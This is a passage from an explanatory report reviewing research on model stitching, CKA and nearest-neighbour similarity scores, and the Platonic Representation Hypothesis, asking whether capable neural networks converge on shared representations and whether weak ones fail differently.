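Network *A*'s late layers can't use *B*'s numbers directly. In the toy example, *A*'s first neuron does what *B*'s second does, so the late layers would receive every number in the wrong place. A stitching layer there only has to reorder them. In general, each output of a stitching layer is a weighted sum of its inputs. In a convolutional network, the layer computes these sums separately at each position in the image, so it can't combine information from different positions.

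The stitching penalty is the error that the swap adds:

penalty = minₛ *L*(*A*₂ ∘ *s* ∘ *B*₁) − *L*(*A*).

Here *B*₁ is the early part of *B*, *A*₂ is the late part of *A*, *s* is the stitching layer, and *L* is the error. The symbol ∘ means that the part on its right feeds into the part on its left, and minₛ means that *s* is the permitted stitching layer with the lowest error. In practice, training finds a good layer, but not necessarily the best. If *A* mislabels 5% of images and the joined network mislabels 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means that *A*'s late layers work at least as well with *B*'s early layers as with *A*'s own.

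This gives stitching two advantages over similarity scores such as CKA, which compares the overall geometry of two representations. Appending 1,000 random numbers to a representation would lower CKA, but a stitching layer could give them zero weight. Similarity scores are also the same in both directions, while stitching results can differ. *B*'s early layers may improve *A* even if *A*'s make *B* worse, so stitching can in principle show that one representation is better than another.

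A flexible enough stitching layer could turn any input into whatever *A*'s late layers need, even if the two networks had learned different things. As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network, with random weights, to a trained one. The penalty was high when the cut came late in the network, so the stitching layer couldn't make up for the missing training there. It was low when the cut came early, evidently because the first few layers of an untrained network keep enough of the image for a stitching layer to recover something usable. A low penalty at those layers is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

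### What happened when networks swapped parts

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks. Bansal and colleagues tested six network designs, with between five and 164 layers. One was a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. For each design, they trained pairs of networks that differed in their random initialization. They could join the two networks in each pair at every layer they tried, with a penalty of at most about 3 points. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave a similar result.

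They conjectured that this holds for almost all the networks that ordinary training produces. Two networks per design are not many for such a broad claim, but a second study supports it. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) independently ran much the same experiment at the same time. They used three convolutional designs and averaged ten runs. One design, ResNet-20, lost almost no accuracy at most layers and kept 80% of its original accuracy in the worst case, a cut after the first layer. Wider networks, with more neurons per layer, were easier to stitch.

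Changing the training method made little difference to how well networks could be stitched together. In supervised training, a network learns from labelled images. In self-supervised training, it first learns a representation from unlabelled images, for instance by treating two altered versions of a photograph as the same thing, and labels are used only to train a simple classifier at the end. Bansal and colleagues took networks that others had trained on ImageNet with three self-supervised methods and stitched their early layers to the late layers of a supervised network. The penalty was at most about 5 points. The supervised network mislabels about 25% of images, so a 5-point penalty would mean a fifth more mistakes. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the penalty was at most 3 points, about the same as for networks that differed only in their random start, even though CKA fell as low as 0.35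 at some layers.

Bansal and colleagues also trained networks on poor labels. One network learned only to tell animals from objects. Others learned the usual ten classes, but with random labels on 10%, 50% or all of the images. (With ten classes, a random label is right a tenth of the time, so the 50% network still had correct labels for about 55% of its images.) When they stitched these networks to a standard one, the first half of the layers worked nearly as well as the standard network's own, except in the network trained on entirely random labels.

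Early layers from several kinds of weak network could all replace those of the same strong network, and the damage appeared in later layers. If each weak network were weak in its own way throughout, coarse labels and noisy labels should have damaged the early layers differently. Failing networks may therefore resemble successful ones in much of what they do, just as the average failing species in the livestock calculation was closer to a successful species than to another failure. Bansal and colleagues didn't stitch the weak networks to each other, so the experiments don't show whether their later layers went wrong in different ways. It is also debatable whether the animals-and-objects network failed at all, since it wasn't trained to do anything harder.

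One experiment tested the "more is better" prediction by joining late layers from a network trained on 10,000 images to early layers from networks trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000. The early layers from the 25,000-image network reduced the error below that of the original 10,000-image network. If the network trained on fewer images had learned to detect sky, and the one trained on more had learned to detect eyes or ears, the weaker network's late layers could not have used the stronger network's features.

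The amount of training data made little difference to the first few layers and a large difference to the middle ones. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained about half the layers, at the start and the end of a network, on only 5,000 images. They then froze those layers and trained the rest on all the images. The resulting network came within 2 or 3 points of a fully trained one.

Training time and width followed the same pattern. Early layers from a network trained for 160 passes through the training images improved the late layers of one trained for 80. Early layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but the reverse didn't hold.

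### Stitching networks that have little in common

These results favour the Anna Karenina scenario only if stitching would have failed between networks with different representations. Later experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small networks of slightly different designs on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs. They joined every block of layers in one network to every block in the other, whereas Bansal and colleagues joined only corresponding blocks. Late layers of one network could be stitched into almost any earlier position in the other with an accuracy near 90%, although the researchers had expected a layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a neighbour or two. If a small loss of accuracy means that two layers are similar, a layer near the end of a network is similar to one near the beginning,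 which few researchers believe.

Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. A late layer may still carry enough information about the image's class that the stitching layer needs only to pass it on. Or, in what they called the hacking hypothesis, the stitching layer may produce a representation that the receiving network would never produce itself but that happens to lead to the right answer. To test this hypothesis, they measured how far the stitching layer's output was from the receiving network's normal representation. The gap was smaller and less consistent than they had predicted, so they drew no conclusion.

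Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for it. They began with a test that any measure of similarity ought to pass, which is that a layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. They also checked whether each layer's best match in a second network, trained from another random start, was the layer in the same position. They compared ordinary stitching with direct matching, in which the stitching layer aims to reproduce the receiving network's own representation of each image, without regard to the final answer. This is how often each method picked the right layer:

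| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stitching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

The ResNets had 8 blocks to choose from and the transformers had 12, so guessing would be right about 12% and 8% of the time. Ordinary stitching was barely better than guessing at matching layers across two transformers. Many of its scores were close to the maximum, so tiny differences could have decided which layer scored highest. That is still a serious problem, because a measure that scores distant layers as high as identical ones is a poor guide to how similar layers are.

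Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to recognise each layer's normal activity. In most cases, the detectors could completely separate the output of an ordinary stitching layer from the receiving network's own activity. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and initialised the stitching layer to copy its input exactly. Training had moved the stitching layer away from this correct solution to get a slightly better score.

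They recommend direct matching instead. It usually produces normal activity when it succeeds, but it is a harder test. Csiszárik and colleagues had tried it on networks from different random starts and found that it often worked fairly well but destroyed accuracy at several layers. Direct matching can also be too strict, because it penalises differences that would not affect the later layers' output.

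### Colour and shape

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) pose the most direct challenge in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They built networks they knew were different. Their images were handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with a fixed colour for each digit, so a network could identify a 0 by its shape or by its red background. To make networks that used only one of these cues, they trained some on digits with randomly coloured backgrounds and others on colours with random digits or no digits.

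They then followed the usual stitching procedure on images where colour and shape agreed. They could stitch the early layers of the colour networks into the shape network at every layer they tried, and the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone. Researchers would usually take this to mean that the two had similar representations.

The colour network's early layers might still have let some information about shape through, so Smith and colleagues removed the shapes. They joined the early layers of a network trained on plain colours to the late layers of one trained on grey digits, and used only plain coloured images to train and test the stitching layer. The late layers had learned to classify digits and now had to classify colours. The joined network classified 100% of the images correctly, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task.

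The important result is that the stitching worked at all. Its accuracy of over 99% isn't remarkable in itself, since telling ten colours apart is easier than reading handwriting. Smith and colleagues argue that stitching works because a good classifier gathers the images of each class into a tight cluster. The stitching layer only has to move the red cluster to the region the late layers classify as zeros, the green cluster to the region they classify as ones, and so on, regardless of what the members of each cluster have in common.

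To check this, they replaced the first network's output with ten artificial clusters, each made by adding small amounts of noise to a random list of numbers. They stitched these to a network trained on digits. This also worked, though less well as the clusters became more diffuse. They also stitched clusters of noise to a network trained on ImageNet. The accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest positions, about 97% at the next one and 100% after that, compared with the network's normal accuracy of 76%.

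Bansal and colleagues' control couldn't have revealed this problem. An untrained network doesn't cluster images by class, so stitching fails at its late layers whether the method detects shared features or only well-separated clusters. A better control would be an equally accurate network that relies on different features, like the colour network.

The criticism has limits. Some pairs did fail to stitch, so a successful stitch still carries some information. In the experiments with plain colours and with noise, the stitching layer also trained on a different task from the one the receiving network had learned, which Bansal and colleagues never did. But the first colour experiment kept to their procedure, and even two networks trained on the same photographs may use different cues. One might recognise aeroplanes by their wings and another by the sky, and ordinary stitching could still join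 them.

### A stricter kind of stitching

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the criticism but think researchers can repair the method by looking at what each network ignores. For example, a network that uses only colour can't tell a red square with a 0 on it from a plain red square, while a network that uses shape can.

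For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's early layers represent it in almost the same way as the original image. The result may look nothing like the original to a person. They then train the stitching layer on these substitutes to match the second network's representations of them. If the second network also represents the substitutes like the originals, the stitching layer learns a mapping that works on ordinary images. If the second network represents them as noise, the stitching layer learns the wrong mapping and fails on ordinary images.

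They tried this with four sources of early layers, all stitched to the same CIFAR-10 network. The sources were the network itself, a copy trained from another random start, a self-supervised network, and a network that had learned to rely on coloured pixels added to the images to give away the answer. With ordinary stitching, all four agreed closely with the receiving network in the deep layers. Direct matching had the same fault, so Balogh and Jelasity's remedy doesn't solve the problem that Smith and colleagues found. With the stricter test, the pixel network's agreement quickly fell to chance. Agreement also fell for the other three, least for the network itself, more for the copy, and most for the self-supervised network.

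The pixel network is a good test case because researchers know what it relies on. The rest of the ordering is less certain, because Athanasiadis and colleagues judge their method partly by whether it ranks the networks as they expect, and they acknowledge that there is no independent way to know how similar two networks are. One version of the method also failed when they stitched a large vision transformer to itself.

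Robust networks are trained on images subtly altered to fool them. Ordinary stitching had suggested that they work like non-robust networks, but the stricter test showed clear differences between the two kinds. Pairs were most similar when both networks were robust.

### Which of the 2021 conclusions survive

The finding that networks can exchange parts with little loss of performance is secure, since two groups found it independently and none of the critics dispute it. It also holds for much larger and more varied networks than those of 2021. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched DINOv2, which learned from images alone, to SigLIP2, which learned from images with text. The usual training worked poorly when they cut the networks early. With a cut after the second of 24 layers, the stitched network labelled only 25.1% of satellite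 photographs correctly. Accuracy rose to 51.7% when they first trained the stitching layer to reproduce the receiving network's final representation and then trained it on the task.

The two networks hadn't changed, so the earlier failure came from the stitching layer's training. This result shows that stitching can fail because training doesn't find the right stitching layer, although Balogh and Jelasity regard a failure to stitch as good evidence that two representations differ.

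Mai and colleagues also partly answer the argument about clusters. They trained a stitching layer near the end of the networks on 1.1 million general images, without labels, and then used it on satellite photographs. Accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 54.7% for a stitching layer trained on satellite photographs. A layer that had only learned where to put each class's cluster shouldn't transfer this well, and this layer was never given any classes to learn.

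A low penalty isn't enough to establish Bansal and colleagues' further claim that networks from different random starts have "essentially equivalent internal representations". Even an untrained network gets a low penalty at the earliest layers, and clusters of noise can get one at late layers. The middle layers offer better evidence, but the colour network fitted the shape network there as well. Their results therefore count against the snowflakes scenario only by showing that successful networks are compatible. They don't show whether the networks rely on the same features. The stricter test suggests that networks from different random starts do have a good deal in common, and that self-supervised and supervised networks have less in common than the 2021 experiments implied.

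Mai and colleagues' results also suggest that successful networks differ. An extra layer can raise accuracy by itself, so they inserted the same kind of stitching layer into each network on its own. With the cut at layer 22, accuracy was 69.9% for DINOv2 and 68.9% for SigLIP2, compared with about 72% when the two were joined in either direction. They think the networks have complementary strengths, which would mean that the networks did not learn exactly the same thing.

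The case for "more is better" is weaker than it first looked, though it still has some support. Smith and colleagues found that the colour network's early layers improved the shape network and that, at some layers, the shape network's early layers also improved the colour network, but each can't be better than the other. They also found that stitching a network to itself raised its accuracy. A negative penalty therefore doesn't show that the borrowed layers are better than the ones they replaced.

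That objection applies less to comparisons that change only the borrowed layers. Bansal and colleagues attached early layers trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images to the same late layers, using the same kind of stitching layer, and accuracy rose with the number of images. Any boost from the stitching layer should have been about the same in all three cases. Mai and colleagues found a similar imbalance with CLIP, an older and weaker vision network. Its early layers held back a stronger network, while its late layers did well with a stronger network's early layers. Both results fit the idea that better networks have more useful early layers, but those layers could be more useful because they keep more information about the image, without being improved versions of the same features.

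Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Bansal and colleagues suggested trying language, where tasks are more varied, and others have begun to do so. *NinaXander* (2026) joins recurrent and transformer language models, and measures separately how much their representations agree and how well one can be recovered from the other. Ordinary stitching does not separate these two quantities, which can differ widely, as the colour and shape networks show.

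## Are capable networks more alike?

Stitching can join networks that have learned quite different things, so it isn't enough to show that capable networks are alike. Most research on whether networks grow more alike as they improve has used similarity scores instead. These scores compare how two networks arrange the same inputs, without training a layer to translate between them.

### Two similarity scores

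CKA, or centered kernel alignment, compares the overall geometry of two representations. To calculate it, subtract a network's average list of numbers from its list for each input. Then, for every pair of inputs *i* and *j*, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The result, *K*ᵢⱼ, is high if the network represents the two inputs in a similar way. If *L*ᵢⱼ is the same quantity for a second network, then

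CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

where each sum covers all pairs. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 for the toy networks A and B from the start of the report, because putting the same neurons in a different order doesn't change any of the products.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which inputs each network places closest together. For each input, find its *k* nearest neighbours in each network, count the neighbours that the two networks share, and divide by *k*. The score is the average over all inputs. Here is an imaginary case with five pictures and *k* = 2:

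| Picture | Nearest two in network A | Nearest two in network B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog, horse | Dog, horse | 2 |
| Dog | Cat, horse | Cat, car | 1 |
| Horse | Dog, cat | Bus, car | 0 |
| Car | Bus, horse | Bus, dog | 1 |
| Bus | Car, horse | Car, horse | 2 |

The networks share six of ten neighbours, so the score is 0.6.

The two scores can disagree almost completely. Suppose each network gives every picture a single number. One network puts three cats at 0, 1 and 3 and three trucks at 100, 101 and 103. The other swaps the positions of the second and third pictures of each kind, putting the cats at 0, 3 and 1 and the trucks at 100, 103 and 101. CKA is 0.999 because both networks place cats far from trucks. But no picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 1 is 0.

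Conversely, two networks can have a high nearest-neighbour score and a low CKA. For example, one network might place four pairs of almost identical pictures at 0, 10, 20 and 30, while the other places the same pairs at 10, 30, 0 and 20. Every picture's nearest neighbour is the other picture in its pair in both networks, so the nearest-neighbour score is 1, but CKA is about 0.

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend towards similarity, even among models of the same kind. They then chose the nearest-neighbour score, arguing that the exact distance between the representations of very different things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The argument is reasonable, but they chose this measure after seeing the weak result from CKA. Their main findings are therefore best read as claims about whether networks place the same items close together.

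### Seventy-eight vision models

The claim that "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way" is based on an experiment with 78 vision models. Huh and colleagues grouped the models by transfer performance, which is how useful a model's representations are for tasks outside its training. For each of 19 image-classification tasks, they trained a simple classifier on each model's representations and counted the task as solved if that classifier's performance was at least 80% of the best among the 78.

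They then used 1,000 photographs of places to calculate the mutual nearest-neighbour score (*k* = 10) for pairs of models in the same group, and averaged the scores for each group. The more tasks the models in a group could solve, the more alike they were. The microbiome studies used much the same design.

The appendix lists the models by type but doesn't give the number in each group:

| Design | Number | Training |
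|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49 | Self-supervised, on two standard photograph collections and 47 other real or synthetic image sets |
| Vision transformer | 17 | Several methods, including DINO, CLIP and labelled ImageNet photographs |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | Self-supervised, on two standard photograph collections and nine synthetic image sets |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | None |

The last row is a network with random weights, which presumably landed in the weakest group. It can't explain much of the result unless that group was tiny. In a group of ten, one network belongs to nine of the 45 pairs, so even if it had nothing in common with the others, it would lower the average similarity by only about a fifth. An untrained network probably does have almost nothing in common with the others, since *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained image encoders scored 30 to 100 times higher for similarity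 than their untrained counterparts.

The training data is a bigger concern. Nearly every ResNet was trained on its own set of images, many of them synthetic. The transformers came from a few families, each in several sizes, and models in the same family are typically trained on the same data by the same method. If transformers made up most of the strongest group, as seems likely, then performance might have little to do with how alike the models are. The strong models may be alike because they had similar training, and the weak ones may differ because each was trained on different images.

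Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with these 78 models. The closest test is in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). They grouped ConvNeXt models, which share one basic design, by their accuracy on ImageNet, and found that similarity within the groups rose steadily with accuracy. They measured similarity by how well a weighted sum of one model's numbers could predict another's, which is a looser standard than having the same neighbours.

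Because the models shared a single design, design can't explain why the weak ones differed. The training data still could, because the models had learned from ImageNet collections of different sizes, and those trained on larger collections were both more accurate and more alike. Yu and colleagues also compared 51 models of four designs with the most accurate one. More accurate models tended to resemble it more, but similarity was much lower between designs than within a design.

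Models with different designs still differ when they are trained on the same data. In *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared 35 vision models, all trained on the standard ImageNet collection, and grouped them into families by design and training method. On CKA, average similarity was 3.9 standard deviations higher within families than between them. The gap was smaller when they measured how well one model's numbers could predict another's, so the families seem to share more information than geometry. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) also found distinct geometries. It compared how vision models spaced 1,854 images, and correlations between models were typically 0.2 to 0.5.

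### Comparing vision with language

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the claim that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they have different designs, goals and kinds of training data. Huh and colleagues named it after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows. The hypothesis goes further than the Anna Karenina scenario, in which successful networks share a representation that might have little to do with the world.

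Comparing vision models with language models is a stricter test than comparing vision models with each other, because a model trained only on text has never processed an image. The researchers took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score.

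The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Better vision models also matched the language models more closely. CLIP models, which learn from pictures and captions together, matched them most closely, but less so after further training to label ImageNet photographs.

The highest score was about 0.16, so the models agreed on between one and two of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain. Part of the shortfall comes from short captions, which leave out much of what is in a picture. In a separate experiment with detailed descriptions and shorter summaries of them, longer text gave higher scores. The result also depended on how the researchers turned a caption into a single list of numbers. Averaging over all the words produced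 the trend, but using only the last word gave no strong sign of similarity.

### Correcting for chance

Two networks can have a positive similarity score even if they have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons why larger networks get higher scores by chance in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

A network's width, meaning how many numbers it produces for each input, can raise CKA without any real similarity. If these lists of numbers are random and much longer than the number of inputs, all the inputs end up almost equally far apart in both networks, which raises CKA just as a real similarity would. If two networks each produce random lists of *d* independent numbers for *n* inputs, CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). In the comparison of vision with language, *d* ranged from 0.19 to 8 times *n*, which would give chance levels from 0.16 to 0.89.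 The real chance levels are lower because the numbers in a trained network's lists are correlated, but they still rise with width.

The other reason is depth. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144, so reporting the best pair of layers tends to give deeper networks higher scores.

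The correction works by shuffling the inputs. Gröger and colleagues pair each picture with a random caption, which removes any real relationship while leaving the width and depth of the networks as they were. They find the highest score across all pairs of layers, repeat this for many shuffles, and set a threshold τ that about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. If the real score is *s*, the corrected score is

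(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if *s* is below the threshold. A CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 would become 0.2. A nearest-neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 would only fall to 0.14.

For any one pair of layers, the nearest-neighbour score expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the width of the networks. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01. For two neighbours among five pictures, it is 0.5, so the score of 0.6 in the first table was barely better than chance.

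Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia pictures. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language-model ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They also found that the models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

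They therefore proposed the "Aristotelian" Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since identical geometry guarantees identical neighbours but not vice versa.

These retests covered the comparisons of vision with language and video with language, but not the 78 vision models. The correction would probably change the result for those models less than it changed the CKA trend, because that experiment used ten neighbours among 1,000 photographs, so the score expected by chance is again about 0.01. The correction also wouldn't address the concern about training data.

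### Neighbours, distances and scale

Later papers dispute what the corrected scores mean. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend in CKA. The threshold is the highest score that shuffled inputs typically reach in any pair of layers, and it rises with the size of the network. But the pair of layers that sets the threshold may not be the pair that matches best on the real inputs. For the first generation of Llama language models, the correction turned a rising trend with size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction. Networks could therefore still be converging in their overall geometry.

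*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the important distinction is between relationships and distances, rather than between local and global structure. The paper introduces a global counterpart to the nearest-neighbour score, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the proportion of links that two networks have in common. After correction, this score was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size, as the nearest-neighbour score did.

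They then weighted each shared link by how closely the two networks agreed on its length. At one setting, a link 10% longer in one network than in the other counted for 39% of its full value. Both scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their previous level, so mismatches of about that size must be common. The rise in scores with model size also flattened as the researchers required closer agreement.

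This is good evidence that the models agree less on distances than on neighbours, but weaker evidence that they share global structure. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so the tree score mostly measured nearest neighbours again. The models shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but there was no established trend with size.

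How local the nearest-neighbour score is depends on the number of inputs. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and in a small collection even those can be loose matches. If the collection has only a few cars, a given car's nearest neighbours will be the other cars in both a vision model and a language model, because nothing closer is available. With millions of captioned pictures, the nearest neighbours in the vision model may be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model are captions about the same make of car.

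*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection from which the models drew their neighbours. A vision model and a language model scored 0.135 with 1,024 inputs, but only 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still thousands of times higher than chance, but it means that the models agreed on fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. When *k* instead grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the score stayed stable.

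Some of this fall comes from the method, as Shi and colleagues point out, because an input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection, which makes the test finer. Models can still pass this finer test, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. With a million inputs, the rise with language-model ability disappeared at *k* = 10 and returned when *k* covered the nearest 1%. The original trend therefore concerns fairly broad groupings of inputs.

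Koepke and colleagues found another limitation in pairing each picture with exactly one caption. The score fell when they added more captions per picture or more pictures per caption. A picture's nearest neighbours then include other pictures with the same caption, while the caption's neighbours belong to different pictures. A low score can therefore reflect how the data is paired rather than a difference between the models.

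### Newer models and clearer captions

The original trend came from language models released up to early 2024. Koepke and colleagues extended it to 55 models, including newer ones, and checked whether the line fitted to the original models predicted how well the newer ones would match a vision model. The line partly predicted this when ability was measured by text prediction or everyday common sense. When ability was measured by tests of science, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic, the line's predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average match for each one. The newer models had higher test scores, but their similarity to the vision model had levelled off.

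Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often say little about the picture. They compared 21 language models with a recent vision model, DINOv3, on several collections. The correlation between similarity and general-knowledge scores was:

| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
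| Short synthetic captions (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Short, noisy Wikipedia captions (WIT) | 0.46 |
| Detailed captions written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same detailed captions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The correlation barely fell when the detailed captions were shortened, so the quality of the description seems to matter more than its length. Similarity was also strongly correlated with scores on a science test (0.73), but not significantly with scores on arithmetic problems. That makes sense if the two kinds of model share knowledge of what things are like, which is of little use in arithmetic.

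These results don't fully contradict the levelling-off. Koepke and colleagues asked whether a line fitted to old models predicts new ones, whereas Herbst and colleagues calculated one correlation across models from BLOOMZ and early Llama to more recent ones. A large gap between old and new models could produce a strong correlation even if similarity had stopped rising among the newest. Settling this would require testing only recent models on detailed captions.

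Measured similarity also depends on the choice of images. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) sorted images by how differently vision models represented them. Similarity between vision and language models was up to twice as high on images that vision models represented alike as on other images. An average score can therefore hide large differences between inputs.

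### Video, sound, robots and brains

Evidence beyond still images is mixed. You et al. found that all 143 pairs of video and language models they tested shared more neighbours than expected by chance, and that similarity increased with model size. Koepke et al. found that similarity rose only slightly with language-model ability for video and not at all for sound, although their sound clips had very terse captions.

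*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds point clouds, which are three-dimensional scans of objects, and proposes that other kinds of model are converging towards language. Its measure takes an input, finds the nearest neighbour in one model, and checks whether the other model leads back to that input. The score was higher from vision to language than from language to vision in 83% of 638 pairs, but the average difference was tiny, at 0.010.

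World models predict how a scene will change after an action, and robots can use them to plan. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such models for five simulated tasks, giving each a different frozen image encoder. They compared the models with a reference model that planned well. Over ten passes through the training data, models with SigLIP and MAE encoders, both transformers, became more like the reference in most tasks, but a model with a ResNet encoder didn't.

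The ResNet model was also the worst planner in four of the five tasks. In one of them it succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the reference. Its failure to converge could therefore be due to its design or its poor planning, and the experiment can't separate the two because it included only one such model. The researchers concluded that similarity was partly independent of planning skill.

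If networks are converging on a model of reality, they might also grow more like brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with fMRI scans. Most of those that looked at size found that larger models predicted brain activity better. But width complicates this comparison too, because a wider network represents each input with more numbers, which gives a statistical model more to predict the scan from. When one of the reviewed studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

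### How close is the agreement?

The maximum score of 1 is a poor standard for judging the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported, because even two good vision models don't reach 1. On the Wikipedia pictures, Herbst and colleagues found top scores of 0.54 between two vision models, about 0.5 between two language models, and 0.14 between a vision model and a language model. On two collections with better captions, some pairs of vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were explicitly trained to match pictures with text. A newer model trained for the same purpose scored higher still. Agreement between vision and language models is therefore substantial, but well below the agreement between models that process the same kind of data.

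Longer descriptions close only part of this gap. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs with the help of another AI model, and the gains levelled off between 100 and 250 words. With the longest captions, CKA between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of its level between vision models. A score that compares the order of all the distances reached only 51% to 58% of its level between vision models. CKA was higher because a few broad contrasts between pictures dominate it, much as the gap between cats and trucks did in the earlier example.

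They conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but organise the details differently, though their own figures are a little less clear-cut. Within single ImageNet classes, where the differences between pictures are fine, agreement between vision and language models on the order of distances reached 77% to 85% of the level between vision models. For the arrangement of whole classes, agreement was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Models given detailed captions may therefore share more fine structure than the Wikipedia captions suggested, although the nearest-neighbour score with a fixed *k* still fell as the researchers added more photographs.

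The best-established similarity is in which inputs the networks broadly group together. This similarity is well above chance between vision and language models, remains after correcting for width and depth, and rises with language-model ability among the models in the original study. Similarity in the exact distances between inputs is weaker, and the evidence on whether overall geometry converges is unsettled. It is also unclear whether the similarity in grouping is still rising among the most recent language models.

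Stronger vision models appear to be more alike, both in the original 78 and in the ConvNeXt family. But the researchers didn't vary ability while keeping the training data the same in either case, so the similarity could come from shared training rather than from ability.

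## Do weak networks fail in different ways?

The weak models among the 78 in Huh and colleagues' study may have differed because many of them were trained on different images. To test whether weak networks fail in their own ways, researchers need to compare weak networks with the same design and training data, so that any differences come from the failure itself.

A network can be weak because it is untrained, because its training stopped too early, or because it has too few neurons for the task. It may also have learned from wrong labels, as some of Bansal and colleagues' networks did, or memorised its training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. These last two problems often occur together, because a network can fit random labels only by memorising them.

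These kinds of weakness may have different effects. In the earlier example with six requirements, systems that met none were as alike as systems that met all six, and systems that met only some varied most. An untrained network is like a system that meets none, and a small network is like one that meets some, so the claim that weak networks fail in different ways could be true of small networks but false of untrained ones.

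### Memorising networks and small networks

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) ran an early test in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with a single shared set of random labels. Both groups fitted their training images almost perfectly, but only the first generalised to new images.

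They compared representations using canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of one network's neurons that correlates as strongly as possible with a weighted sum of the other's, then a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The distance between the networks is 1 minus the average of these correlations, with more weight on the sums that account for more of the layer's activity. Two networks that hold the same information in different mixtures, like the ones with neurons for fur and size, have a distance of zero.

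In the early layers, all the networks were about equally alike. In the later layers, the generalising networks were clearly more alike than the memorising ones. The memorising networks were as different from each other as from the generalising networks.

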